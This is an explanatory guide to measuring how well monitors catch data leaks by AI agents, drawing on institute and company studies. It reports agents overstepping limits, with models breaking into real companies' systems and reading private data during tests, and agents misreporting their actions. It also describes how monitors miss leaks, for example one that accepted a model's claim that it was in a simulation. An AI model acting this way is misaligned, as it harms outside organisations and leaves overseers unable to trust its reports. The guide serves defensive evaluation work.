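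Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to recognise unsafe code. After training, it missed none of the new examples of unsafe code, down from 59%, and falsely flagged only 3% of harmless examples. But it missed 86% of the code that exploited a loophole in the task.

A monitor trained on the full collection of 153,581 examples missed 70% of the unseen loophole cases, while the untrained model missed 49%. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with a model twice the size. Both models are small, so larger ones may generalise better. The firm could still face a similar problem without training a model, if its staff kept adjusting a prompt until the monitor caught the leaks in a familiar set.

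A class can serve this purpose only once. After the builder has studied and corrected the misses, the class becomes part of development, and the next test needs a new one. Anthropic faces this problem. After Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises, it added similar situations to its pre-release tests. Before the incidents, it had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, and it expects that other gaps remain.

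### Marked data as ground truth

The firm needs to know which test sessions actually leaked data before it can count a monitor's misses. If a language model labels the sessions by reading the transcripts, the test measures whether the monitor agrees with another monitor. When both have the same blind spot, the leaks they miss won't be counted.

A more reliable method is to track where the data goes. The tester fills the database with invented customers, gives each a unique detail, and controls every mailbox and website that the agent can reach. After each run, a program searches what arrived there for those details and checks each match against a table, which the firm wrote beforehand, of who may receive what. The result therefore does not depend on anyone's opinion of the message.

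Rewording can remove such a marker, so to test for a leaked diagnosis, the tester can choose one of four illnesses at random for each run and check whether a reader of the delivered message can name it. Guessing would succeed a quarter of the time, so a much higher rate shows that information got through. Hidden influence is even harder to detect, because the message contains only an ordinary hour. The tester can build a test agent whose offered hour depends on the interview, or run the task many times with and without the interview and compare the offers.

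The agent's own account is a poor substitute. Baek and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that noted it must not reveal a customer's internal risk flags. It then sent the customer a message listing them and reported that it had kept them private. In another run, an agent wrote that it had attached a handbook to an e-mail that had no attachment.

Completing a task correctly is not evidence that an agent handled data safely. In Singapore's runs of the delayed-order task, two of the three agents met every requirement for correct work in all their runs, but neither had a run that met every requirement for handling data.

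The institutes used a language model as judge. To make judging easier, they replaced broad questions about sensitive information with factual ones, such as whether any e-mail contained an access key, and had the judge check the e-mail that the agent sent. This is a reasonable compromise where a program cannot recognise the leaked content, but people should check a sample of the verdicts. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that people and the judge disagreed on 18% of safety verdicts in an earlier round of tests. One common error was to count an agent's access to sensitive data as a leak when nothing had left the system.

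Tracing the data also shows which sessions ended before a leak could occur. If an agent crashes before it writes any e-mail, there is no leak to detect, so a monitor that raises no alert should not be counted as right or wrong. In such cases, the institutes marked the safety criteria "not applicable" and left them out of the safety score. In the earlier round, this applied to 82% of the safety criteria for the weakest model in Korea's runs, so its safety score of 59.6% was based on only 47 verdicts. A report should give the number of excluded cases beside the score, because a high number means that the evaluation barely tested for the risk.

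### Leaks that nobody noticed

Real sessions cannot replace planted leaks, because nobody knows how many leaks real sessions contain. For example, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for break-ins by its own models and reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026). Anthropic could reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

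The search, which relied on AI agents, missed a fourth incident, from January. It came to light in August, after staff collected more transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the model used a password it found to gain administrator access to an outsider's machine, collected further credentials and read one person's private information.

If a tester had used the July results as an answer key and treated all other runs as harmless, the tester would have counted a flag on the January run as a false alarm and given credit to a monitor that ignored it. The insurance firm could make the same mistake if it treats last year's messages as harmless because nobody complained. Before the firm uses real sessions to count false alarms, people should read every flagged session and a random sample of the rest.

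### Shortcuts in the test cases

Test cases can give away the answer by accident. Xu's work on the ceiling for recall depended on cases that contain no evidence of a leak, but Xu found this problem in an earlier version of them. For each of 40 kinds of personal detail, Xu had handwritten one value belonging to the user and one belonging to another customer. Two leading language models checked the pairs and agreed that nobody could tell the leaked value from the right one in any of them.

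The sign test, a simple statistical check, contradicted them. In 28 of the pairs, one value was clearly larger, later or of a higher grade than the other. If Xu had written the pairs without bias, the leaked value would have been the larger one in about half of these. It was the larger one in 25. Chance would produce a split this uneven only about once in 36,000 tries. A monitor could therefore beat guessing by flagging large values, without understanding the request.

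Xu rebuilt the test with random draws, and three findings collapsed:

| Finding in the first version | Result after the repair |
|---|---|
| One model stayed at 50% whatever help it received | It reached 79% |
| Reasoning made monitors worse | The effect reversed |
| Monitors scored 90% when they had the user's true value but no rule for using it | They scored 68.2% |

In the last case, the monitors had partly relied on the size of the value instead of the true value they had received.

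The insurance firm can prevent much of this by deciding at random which cases are leaks. A clerk could write the e-mail to the collection agency first, and a coin toss could then decide whether the test database lists the contract as current or ended. Since the e-mail is written before the coin toss, its wording can't depend on the result. The firm can also run a simple program that uses only features such as message length and time of day. If that program can separate the leaks from their harmless counterparts, the cases contain a shortcut and need rewriting.

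### A joint-miss table

If the firm uses several monitors, it should test all of them on the same cases and keep every verdict. It can then count the leaks that both monitors in each pair miss, which can't be calculated from their separate miss rates.

Anthropic's review of the break-ins does not establish how many incidents its monitors would have missed together. The review checked whether current monitors would have caught the three incidents from July. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them. A second monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic does not identify the incident that auto mode would have missed, so the two monitors together would have missed one of the three if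 it was the same incident, and none if it was not.

For the insurance firm, a table for two of the classes might look like this (the counts are invented). The third monitor is a program that looks up each recipient in the register of contracts.

| Monitors | Hidden source, missed of 60 | Expired permission, missed of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 42 | 57 |
| Data-flow tracker | 9 | 58 |
| Register check | 60 | 3 |
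| Judge and tracker | 7 | 56 |
| Judge and register check | 42 | 3 |
| Tracker and register check | 9 | 3 |
| All three | 7 | 3 |

The register check looks almost useless on the first class, and the tracker looks almost useless on the second, but together they miss only 12 of the 120 leaks. Adding the judge catches two more. The firm needs the same table for each of the other classes to decide whether the judge's extra catches justify its cost and false alarms. It should measure all the counts at thresholds that keep the monitors' combined false alarms within its limit.

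### The whole pipeline

A flag stops nothing unless someone or something acts on it. In many companies a leak has to pass through several stages before a person sees it: a monitor must cover the session, the monitor must flag it, later filters must keep the flag, and a reviewer must recognise the leak. The share of leaks that the company catches is the product of four rates:

share caught = covered × flagged × kept by filters × recognised by reviewers

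Each rate applies only to the leaks that the previous stage passed on. Suppose the firm's monitors cover 95% of leaks and flag 90% of those, and its filters keep 95% of the flags. Suppose also that its reviewers reject 76% of the leaks they see, as the best-informed group of volunteers did in the study of approval prompts. The firm then catches 62% of leaks, although its monitors' recall is 90%.

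Companies publish only parts of this chain. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examined how OpenAI and Anthropic check the monitors that review their own agents' completed work. Both companies use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many of the flagged transcripts reach a person after later filters, which can discard some. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript its employees had flagged independently. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious cases.

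GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, recommends that companies report four figures:

- the share of their models' output that they monitor, for each type of use
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the share of those that reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It adds that the second and third figures are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

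Coverage, the first of these figures, can differ widely within one company. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes METR's study of coverage at OpenAI. According to *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026), METR estimated that in July 2026 monitoring covered 99.2% of internal Codex traffic but only about 75% to 94% of agent traffic through a second interface.

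To measure the reviewers' share, the firm can add planted leaks to their normal queue without identifying them. The leaks should be rare and spread over the day. The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's study of permission prompts suggests that a reviewer who has just approved fifty harmless messages will read less carefully than one who expects every second message to be a leak.

If a monitor reviews sessions afterwards, slow detection lets more data leave, so the firm should report how much had left before anyone reacted. If the monitor holds messages until a reviewer decides, it delays legitimate messages too, so the firm should report how long those waited.

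### Cost

The Singapore institute found it slow and difficult to write criteria that covered every relevant way to leak data, and each task needed 5 to 15 criteria. The two institutes ran 720 sessions in the later round, and people checked a tenth of them by hand.

The computing can be cheap. Xu's experiments made about 26,900 calls to language models and cost about $6. The cases were mostly short exchanges that a program could generate and score, so a test with long agent sessions would cost more. Staff time is likely to be the larger expense, because someone has to invent plausible customers, permissions and errors.

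The firm can spread that expense by recording the sessions once and running every new monitor on the recordings. This works for monitors that only read. When a monitor blocks an action, however, the agent often looks for another route, so the firm still needs some live runs to find out whether the data leaves that way.

### Realism

An artificial test can change how an agent behaves. In earlier tests, the institutes saw that addresses such as bob@example.com led agents to assume the situation was invented. They then used realistic names and web domains, and Korea used a real Slack workspace. In the later round, agents rarely mentioned being in a test, and did so only in a flight-booking task. In one of those runs, the booking site would not open, and the agent made up the reservation details because it believed it was in a demonstration.

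Monitors can also assume that nothing real is at stake. The monitor that would have missed Claude Mythos 5's upload accepted the model's claim that this was so. If test sessions look artificial, a monitor may dismiss a leak that it would flag in real work, or flag a planted leak only because of its recognisable style. The firm can check for this by asking people to sort a mixture of real and test sessions. If people can tell which are which, a monitor may be able to as well.

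Differences between two monitors' results mean little unless both ran in the same test system, because the same tasks can produce different results in different systems. Teams from Singapore and Korea shared their scenarios, scoring criteria and judge model but built their test systems separately. One agent completed 58.3% of Singapore's six tasks correctly and safely in Singapore's system, and 35.0% in Korea's.

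Anthropic says building evaluations that represent how a model behaves in real use is an open research problem. OpenAI's latest monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but the company says the exercise is easier for the monitor, according to IT Brief UK. Such a test supports conclusions about the classes of attack it contains, but it can't be used to estimate the total number of leaks in real traffic, because nobody knows how common each class is there.

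Safety also limits how realistic a test should be. Anthropic's four incidents began as tests that should have had no internet access. An exfiltration test gives an agent a reason and an opportunity to send data out, so the firm should use invented records and confirm that its test network is closed before the first run.

### Test cases in training data

If a company publishes its test cases, they may end up in the training data of future models. A monitor built on such a model could then recognise those cases but still miss new leaks. Keeping all the cases secret avoids this, but then outsiders cannot check the test.

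Xu's program draws new random values for every run, so a model gains nothing by memorising the old ones. The model could still learn the structure of the test, for example that the leak is always in one stated value. The firm could therefore keep one class private and replace it after each round, while publishing its method, a few examples and the full results. An outside auditor could check the private class.

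### A worked report

The following table uses invented counts to show how the insurance firm might report its results. Each of the 300 leaks comes from a separate scenario and has a harmless twin. The firm set all thresholds beforehand, using other data, and the builder of the monitors never saw the "earlier session" class. All sessions ran with the firm's normal settings, so a leak through an unmonitored route counts as a miss. The final column gives the share of leaks that got out, or of harmless actions that reviewers stopped, with a 95% Wilson interval.

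| Class | Cases | Flagged by any monitor | Stopped after review | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60 | 60 | 58 | 3% (1–11%) |
| Hidden source | 60 | 53 | 44 | 27% (17–39%) |
| Expired permission | 60 | 57 | 51 | 15% (8–26%) |
| Earlier session (unseen) | 60 | 20 | 14 | 77% (65–86%) |
| Hidden influence | 60 | 0 | 0 | 100% (94–100%) |
| Harmless twins | 300 | 27 | 8 | 3% (1–5%) |
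| Ordinary actions | 20,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.005% (0.001–0.03%) |

The table has no row for all leaks combined because the total would depend on the choice of 60 cases per class. Alongside the table, the firm should report how many sessions it excluded because no data got out, what share of the agent's actions its monitors cover, and how long messages were held. The joint-miss tables and individual verdicts belong in an appendix, so that others can calculate what a different combination of monitors would have caught.

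The firm needs a different fix for each row. In the hidden-source class, the monitors missed seven leaks and reviewers let through nine others that a monitor had flagged, so the firm should first improve what reviewers see. In the earlier-session class, the monitors missed most leaks, so the firm needs a tracker that keeps its labels between sessions. The monitors never flag hidden influence, so the firm has to prevent it by having the agent write its offers in a separate run.
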